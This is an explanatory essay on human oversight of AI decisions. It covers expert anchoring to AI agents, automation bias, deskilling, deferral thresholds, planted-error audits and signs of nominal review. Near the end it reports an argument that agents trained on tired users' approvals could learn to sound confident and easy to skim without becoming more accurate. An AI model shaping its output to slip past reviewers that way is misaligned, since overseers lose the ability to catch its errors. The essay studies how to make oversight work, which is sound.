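People who see a number or opinion before forming their own often stay too close to it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and it happens without any AI. In one experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The false prices influenced the agents as much as the students. The students admitted being influenced, while most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

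AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task themselves, can anchor a person's judgement repeatedly during one piece of work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. It draws on a trial reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. In the trial, 50 professional analysts used Anthropic's Claude Code to study an advice service for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end the service.

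*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts faced on which competent people could differ. These included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and whether to give large farms more weight. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

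The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's preference by chance.

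According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet to change. But even when an analyst already had a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst adopted the agent's view 60% of the time.

When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor reading these explanations to check whether a human had really decided would have found little sign of the agent's influence.

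The analysts didn't necessarily make any mistakes, because both options were defensible in each case. The AI also seems to have prevented errors. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though the gap in serious flaws is very large.

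For a single analysis, most organisations would probably accept more influence from the agent in exchange for fewer flaws. That influence matters more when many teams use the same model. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preferences picked the same options on all five decisions, including the final recommendation, in 91% of runs. Ten teams could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake it for ten independent judgements.

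The trial used one task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The researchers had also instructed the agent to take a side. An agent that presented both options fairly might have had less influence.

### Whether it helps to decide first

If the first answer acts as an anchor, reviewers should do better when they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, and the evidence for it is mixed.

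In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in a simulated court with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

Schlicker and colleagues expected the same result in their experiment on heart sounds, in which the AI became steadily less accurate. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their classification. Overall, they did no better than the participants who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, when every AI answer was wrong, they classified 52% of the recordings correctly, compared with 65% for the other group.

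This is surprising, because recording an answer first should help most when the AI is wrong. A loss of confidence may explain part of it. The researchers had told participants the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests. As the AI got worse, participants who answered first became less confident in their own answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI. They may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

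Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed. People may find it easier to notice that a tool makes mistakes than that it is getting worse. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 82% of participants said, when asked, that they had detected errors in an AI's advice, as did 93% of those warned beforehand. But that study used a different classification task, which may have made the errors more obvious.

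Deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps less when the AI is usually right. In Everett and colleagues' trial of written medical cases, doctors who answered first and then revised scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers tend to pay less attention when errors are rare. Suppose an AI makes one error in 1,000 decisions and a proper check takes five minutes. A careful reviewer would work for about 83 hours, on average, for each error they encountered. A reviewer who approved 500 decisions without looking would have a 61% chance of letting no errors through, so a manager could easily mistake them for a careful one.

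In research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may need to spend more to motivate people to oversee it. This spending may be worthwhile if the rare failures are expensive, but it reduces the savings from using the AI.

Rarity can also change how much evidence a reviewer needs before raising an alarm. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that when software sorts scans by risk, the high proportion of cancers in the high-risk list may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. By the same reasoning, radiologists might become more reluctant to recall women from the low-risk list, where they would need to find the cancers the software had underrated.

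Most experiments show little about how reviewers handle rare errors, because researchers include many errors so that they have enough to count. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, and in the last block of the heart-sound experiment every suggestion was wrong. Reviewers of a real system would see far fewer errors, but they might miss a larger share of them than these experiments suggest.

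Frequent false alarms can also make people stop paying attention. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, so a doctor who ignored an alert would usually have been right. Doctors also saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to notice how badly the system performed overall.

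### Time pressure and repeated approvals

Even an attentive reviewer may not have time to check properly, and Cigna's doctors were an extreme case of this. Suppose a proper check takes six minutes and catches 80% of errors. A reviewer can check 70 decisions in a seven-hour day. If the agency sends 280 a day, the reviewer can check only a quarter of them, and will catch about 20% of the errors instead of 80% unless they can tell which decisions look risky.

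The main studies of AI review contain little experimental evidence on how time pressure, fatigue and competing demands affect reviewers. Schlicker and colleagues say these would probably make oversight harder, but they didn't test them. Their participants missed many of the AI's errors even though they could replay each recording as often as they liked.

In Iqbal (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, twenty professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less. A manager who counted only finished work would therefore have preferred the people who checked less. Participants chose how much to delegate,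 so some may have delegated more and made more mistakes because they were less skilled.

People may also tire of approving the same kind of action over and over. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an analysis of millions of interactions with Anthropic's models. Experienced users of Claude Code let it work for long periods instead of approving each step, but they interrupt it more often during complex tasks. This could be partly fatigue, or a sensible way to save attention for the steps where mistakes are most likely. We can't tell which from the number of interruptions, because it doesn't measure how many errors the users caught.

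### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to check it, a problem known as *deskilling*. Sánchez found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), with direct evidence of this in clinical diagnosis.

Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at procedures the doctors performed without the AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

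That would be a worrying loss of skill in such a short time, but there are other possible explanations. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and those who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas. Doctors may also have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit they might lose after a few weeks without it. The study doesn't show whether the fall lasted.

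Patients could still benefit overall even if using AI weakens doctors' own skills. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of procedures before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 22% without it and 32% with it. They then find more adenomas than before if they use AI in more than 60% of procedures. But the loss of skill still matters for human review, because reviewers most need their own skill when the machine is wrong.

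Schlicker and colleagues suggest that recording an independent judgement first might help doctors keep their skills, though it takes longer. Cognitive forcing could therefore be useful over several years even if it doesn't reduce errors in the short term, but their experiment was too short to test this.

### Algorithm aversion

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

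*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* cites research showing that people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's. The paper suggests this may be why doctors in an earlier experiment that included some wrong advice rated the AI's correct advice lower than did doctors who saw only correct advice.

Aversion to AI advice might help explain why radiologists in the knee study that Campagner and colleagues analysed rejected it so often when it was correct. Or they may just have been reluctant to change their minds, whoever disagreed with them.

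The same reviewer can suffer from both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Suppose a caseworker notices that a system has misread a claimant's date of birth. The caseworker might then distrust the system's next ten decisions, all correct, and still approve another with a mistake that is harder to see. In that case aversion raises *f* without raising *c*.

People's stated opinions of a machine also don't reliably predict how they use it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues found in *Do as AI say* (2021) that radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but were no less likely to be misled by it.

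### Would a wrong colleague do as much damage?

Gaube and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of AI. They gave 265 doctors eight chest X-rays each, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

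Wrong advice made the doctors much less accurate, and where they thought it came from made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the doctors from other specialties gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

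These results suggest that some of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary effect of bad information. A radiologist who trusts a colleague's wrong reading would make much the same mistake. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment can't separate this effect from a bias specific to AI because every suggestion was labeled as coming from an AI.

Telling reviewers whether a decision came from a person or an AI sometimes matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so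 the suggested mark was either too harsh or too lenient.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

With the harsh mark, the raw difference between the labels was 0.20 points, rising to 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions. Teachers were therefore more willing to leave a student's mark too low when they thought an AI had set it. With the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference.

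Goulas and colleagues attribute this mainly to how competent the AI seemed when it was strict. That explanation is uncertain because the teachers answered questions about competence only after grading and, on average, rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

The label also accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark still gave marks that were 1.38 points from the fair one on average, nearly half of the original three-point error. Some of that gap may reflect how they normally grade, since no group graded the work without a suggested mark.

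Advice from software differs from a colleague's in ways that these experiments hold constant. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software often gives its answer first and may not allow any discussion.

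## Conditions under which human review works

An organisation can control some of the reasons its reviewers fail. A caseworker with excellent judgement will still miss errors if they have 40 seconds per file and can't phone the claimant.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that people oversee AI mainly to reduce risk. It argues that a person can do this only by meeting four conditions.

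| Condition | In a benefits office | In a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: they can change the result | The caseworker can reverse a refusal before the letter goes out | The radiologist can order a recall as well as cancel one |
| Epistemic access: they know enough to see when and how to step in | The caseworker can see the payslips and knows which rule the system applied | The doctor can see the scan and the patient's history, and knows the software's weak points |
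| Self-control: they can pay attention and act on their own decision | The work isn't so dull or rushed that the caseworker's mind wanders | The doctor isn't exhausted after a night shift |
| Fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly | The caseworker wants the right decision more than a quick one | The doctor has no financial reason to approve the output |

Each condition can fail even when the others are met. A caseworker may spot a wrong refusal but have no real way to correct it, for example because the office ignores overrides by default.

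Sterz and colleagues point out that someone with power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the result. So operators who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a failure should not be blamed for it. Elish made the same point in criticizing moral crumple zones.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the setting. This makes their conditions more useful for explaining why review failed than for showing that it works. A doctor can have full authority, complete notes and the best intentions and still overrule an AI that is usually right. Sterz and colleagues could answer that this doctor lacks epistemic access, because the doctor can't tell which outputs are wrong, but a hospital would have to measure the doctor's overrides to find that out.

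### What later accounts add

In 2025, the EDPS adopted these conditions but replaced Sterz and colleagues' requirement of self-control with "agency", meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. This change emphasizes the workplace more than the reviewer's state of mind.

The EDPS's example of Polish job centres shows that even alert, well-meaning reviewers can do very little when their workplace doesn't support them. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

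Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly ambitious goals for the person overseeing the AI: taking over when it fails (handover), finding and correcting its errors (error detection), and getting better results with it than either would alone (synergy). Only synergy fully accounts for cases where reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one.

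One proposal spreads the work of review across an organisation. In its example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can correct one patient's report, but cannot easily notice that the software has become less accurate over several months. A safety officer who monitors the combined results can notice this, and a committee can then restrict the software to certain patients.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise helped to find gaps in the plans, but it didn't test whether the plans reduced errors. Most oversight designs have the same limitation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, notes that independent evaluations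 of such designs have mostly used simulated conditions.

### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation can automate the decisions its AI is likely to get right and send the rest to people. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a system should do this. Let *h* be the chance that the AI is right at a given level of confidence, and *E* the cost of a wrong decision. Accepting the AI's answer then has an expected cost of *E*(1 − *h*). Sending the case to a person costs *M*, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay to other cases in the queue. The system should send the case to a person if

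*E*(1 − *h*) > *M*, or equivalently *h* < 1 − *M*/*E*

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. A wrong decision costs €400, and a proper check takes 15 minutes and costs €15. If there is no queue for checks, a check is worth its cost when the automated decision's probability of being correct is below 1 − 15/400, or about 96%.

| AI's confidence | Claims | AI's accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
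| Very high | 500 | 99% | 5 |
| High | 300 | 95% | 15 |
| Medium | 120 | 80% | 24 |
| Low | 80 | 55% | 36 |

By this rule, the office should check every claim below "very high" confidence, which would take 125 hours. But it has only 50 reviewer hours a week, enough for 200 claims. As the queue grows, each extra case delays others, so *M* rises and the threshold falls. The office ends up checking only the 200 claims with medium or low confidence.

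Those 200 claims contain 60 of the 80 errors. If reviewers correct 70% of the wrong outputs and spoil 5% of the right ones, they fix 42 errors and create seven, so the total falls from 80 to 45. If the office picked 200 claims at random instead, reviewers would fix about 11 errors and create about nine. It could also use the 50 hours to spend three minutes on every claim. If reviewers working at that speed corrected 20% of errors and spoiled 2% of right outputs, they would fix 16 errors and create 18.

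Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, which makes review look more useful than it is. Reviewers who correct 70% of the AI's errors but wrongly change 5% of its correct decisions reduce total errors only where the AI is less than about 93% accurate. If the office hired more of these reviewers to check the 300 high-confidence claims, they would fix about 11 errors and introduce about 14.

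The threshold should also depend on the stakes. If a wrongful refusal costs €4,000, the threshold for refusals rises to 99.6% even before a queue forms. The office would have good reason to spend most of its hours on refusals, provided its reviewers rarely overturn correct ones.

All of this depends on the AI's confidence reliably predicting its accuracy. In the example, reviewers never see 20 errors because the AI was confident in those answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI for public services, warns that the scores a system uses to route cases may not be validated measures of confidence in its final answer.

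An office that stops checking a group of cases also stops learning how accurate the AI is on them. To address this, Saketos and colleagues propose a method that assumes the worst about the AI's accuracy at each confidence level until reviewers have checked enough cases. They tested it on simulated data and on maths and medical questions, so the results don't show how it would work with real caseworkers.

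*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for when it is safe to stop reviewing. If an error rate of *q* is acceptable, the office needs about 3/*q* audits in a row without an error. For a rate of 1% that means 300 clean audits, and for 0.1% it means 3,000. (The rule assumes that the auditor would have found any errors.)

An office in the EU that used deferral would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the 800 claims that nobody checks are decided automatically.

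### Facts the system lacks

Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they have information the system lacks. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives examples. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or misread a blank address field when the person's address is protected. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment.

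The Dutch Data Protection Authority tells designers to ask whether reviewers have or can get more information than the algorithm, and whether they can correct its data. It warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider other facts. It published final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

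Some of the best evidence from real decisions supports giving reviewers information that the algorithm lacks. The hotline staff in Allegheny County and the best bail judges had such information. The students in Zurich did not, and their adjustments made a model's predictions slightly worse.

More information can also do harm. The Dutch authority notes that reviewers may bring in their own biases, and that asking for more documents can burden the person concerned.

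Reviewers also need information that can expose the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident in their checks but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. In a benefits office, a reviewer could look for such evidence by calling the claimant's employer rather than rereading the system's summary.

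### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a reviewer if it reveals a mistake, for example by showing that the system counted the same income twice. But it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with an AI's help. When the AI recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

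The EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people benefit from being right. Explanations therefore seem most useful when checking them takes much less effort than solving the problem again. They are less helpful in unusual cases, because they mostly describe how the system normally reaches decisions and may not show that a case is beyond what it can handle.

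Confidence scores could help reviewers decide where to look, but Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent results for them. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest using the scores to decide who sees a case rather than showing them to the reviewer. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first has also had mixed results.

### Planting known errors

A manager can measure how often reviewers catch errors by secretly adding wrong outputs to their work. Security staff who screen X-ray images already use a version of this called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests that similar tools could keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

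PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch draft recommends "mystery shopping" with deliberately wrong outputs. The office has to remove these before they affect anyone.

One or two planted errors are too few to estimate a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. If the reviewer catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. A small office may therefore have to measure its reviewers as a group.

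*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A wrong date of birth is easier to plant than a plausible misreading of someone's payslips. An office could partly solve this by reusing real errors found through appeals, with the personal details changed.

The office also has to include cases where it knows the output is right and count how many the reviewer overturns, because a catch rate alone means little.

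Planting errors among the decisions under review may improve review as well as measure it. If an AI makes one error in 1,000 decisions and the office plants ten more, reviewers see 11 errors instead of one and have more reason to stay alert. If this helps them catch more errors, the measured catch rate only applies while the planting continues.

### Caseloads and the cost of overriding

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of work persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. A small excess is enough. If a team can properly check 200 cases a week and receives 210, its backlog after six months is 260 cases, more than a week's work, and the easiest way to clear it is to check less carefully.

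A caseload limit prevents this by forcing managers to hire more reviewers, accept delays or openly automate some decisions. The right limit depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. There is little experimental evidence on how many cases are too many, so an office would have to find its own limit, for example by checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors as their caseloads rise.

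Reviewers also need to be able to override an output without taking on extra work. Suppose an office expects 20 decisions an hour, and approving an output takes three minutes. If an override takes 15 minutes because the reviewer has to write a report, each override puts the reviewer 12 minutes behind. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let a bad output stand if they would have to file a report after overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the output, which makes the effort more equal.

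Speed targets can have the same effect. According to the EDPS, many staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also reports that the professionals in the European Commission's experiment on discriminatory AI tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues suggest that such conflicts are likely when the same person has to meet a business goal and oversee the system, such as a hiring manager who must fill a post and check for unfairness.

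A court or office that protects reviewers from punishment for overriding should still check their overrides. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made decisions worse by overriding, so reviewers need to learn which of their overrides were right. The court or office can tell them this without setting a target for how many overrides to make.

### Appeals and aggregate results

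Appeals let the person affected supply facts that neither the system nor the first reviewer had. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends judging an appeals process by how easy it is to use, how long it takes, how many decisions it corrects and whether the same mistakes recur. It also recommends that a different person re-examine the case. People may not know about the process or may fear the consequences of complaining, so a low number of appeals doesn't prove that they are satisfied.

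An office can estimate how many errors its appeals miss by checking a random sample of the cases nobody appealed. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims, 30 people appeal and 24 win. Staff then re-examine a random 100 of the other 970 refusals and find ten were wrong. This suggests that about 97 of the 970 were wrong, about four times as many as the appeals corrected.

Monitoring the combined results can reveal discrimination and other patterns that reviewers miss. It also gives an institution grounds to withdraw a system, which fits Green's view that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm in the first place. The main drawback is that monitoring happens after decisions are made. The EDPS notes that people may already have been harmed by the time a sample reveals an error, and that those outside the sample may get no correction. It recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the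 system's confidence is lower.

Appeals and monitoring also fail if nobody acts on them, as happened with Robodebt.

### When the work itself wears reviewers down

Most experiments on review last an hour or two, but reviewers may do the job for years. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week the tutors read at least five conversations and commented on how the AI should have behaved.

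The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable. But they found the task repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. They also disagreed about what the AI should do. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and then the opposite problem in another.

In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes to the system:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
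- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments
- a way to save conversations for later
- a way to send messages to students
- an update to the AI based on the tutors' earlier comments

Tutors most valued the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which created a sense of community. They liked the feedback and the AI update but wanted both more often. They valued the save and message functions less, and they still doubted that their work had an effect.

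Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for missing feedback or the lack of an agreed standard. If nobody has decided whether the AI should give short hints or full explanations, each tutor has to invent a rule. This explanation is plausible, but the study had only eight participants and no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for about three weeks. The study measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the AI's errors they caught.

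Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an AI agent repeatedly asks for approval, its user gets tired and starts to skim. The user also loses skill by doing less of the underlying work, and gets even less practice as the agent improves.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, this training could make the agent's output sound more confident and be easier to skim without making it more accurate, which would weaken review further.

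The argument about skill has some support, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, although that study's results have other possible explanations. Much of the evidence on fatigue comes from users' own reports, and the training loop is a possibility that Mitchell and colleagues did not observe. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent gives them actions to authorise, often faster than they can follow.

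Their remedies include regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and limits on what an AI agent may do without permission. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before someone reviews it, so that people approve fewer trivial steps. If doctors work without AI one day in ten, and the AI helps patients, those seen that day may get worse care. Doctors could avoid this by practising on past cases, but they would then have less time for current ones.

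### Telling effective review from nominal review

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes how regulators could test oversight with checklists or experiments. A checklist is cheaper and can confirm that reviewers have training and an override button, but it can't show whether they catch errors.

Two imaginary benefits offices would pass such a checklist. They use the same AI, which gets 950 of every 1,000 cases right. Their staff would get 880 right on their own.

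| Measure | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per case | 9 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Independent information | Staff can phone claimants and employers | Staff see only the AI's summary |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 40% |
| Planted errors caught | 65% | 30% |
| Correct decisions per 1,000, with review | 968 | 944 |

Per 1,000 cases, Office A's reviewers override the AI correctly 24 times and wrongly six times, while Office B's override it correctly 12 times and wrongly 18 times. Office B still gets 64 more cases right than its staff would without the AI, so it could truthfully report that combining people and AI had improved its decisions. But it would get six more right if it removed its reviewers. To find this out, it would have to compare its results with those of the AI alone as well as those of unaided staff.

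The rate at which reviewers override an automated system doesn't show by itself whether review works. A low rate may mean that the AI is accurate, that reviewers aren't looking, or that managers discourage overrides. The European Data Protection Supervisor mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That would be a good result if the other 5% were the tool's mistakes, but not if the tool was wrong far more often. A high rate may mean that reviewers are overturning correct outputs. PPC Land reports that under the Dutch draft, the frequency of overrides is only a "starting point for further investigation".

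The override rate is more useful when the office knows how often the AI is wrong. If the AI makes errors in 10% of cases and reviewers override 2%, at least four fifths of its errors get through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't reviewing. This is a fair conclusion after thousands of cases but not after 50, because with an error rate of 1%, a reviewer has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases.

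The office can find out which overrides were right by asking a second caseworker to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. The sample should include cases where the reviewer accepted the AI's answer as well as overrides, because the accepted cases contain the errors that reviewers missed. Where the right answer is a matter of judgement, the office has to agree on a standard first, or it will only measure how often two caseworkers disagree.

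Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but it is easy to misread. A reviewer may need only forty seconds to check a date, and can spend nine minutes on a file without reading it closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how review times change, such as whether they fall while approval rates stay the same, or don't rise when the work becomes more complex.

They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change how they work just to score well. If an office set a minimum time per case, reviewers could leave files open while they did something else. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as reviewers can't recognise them and are marked down for overturning correct outputs.
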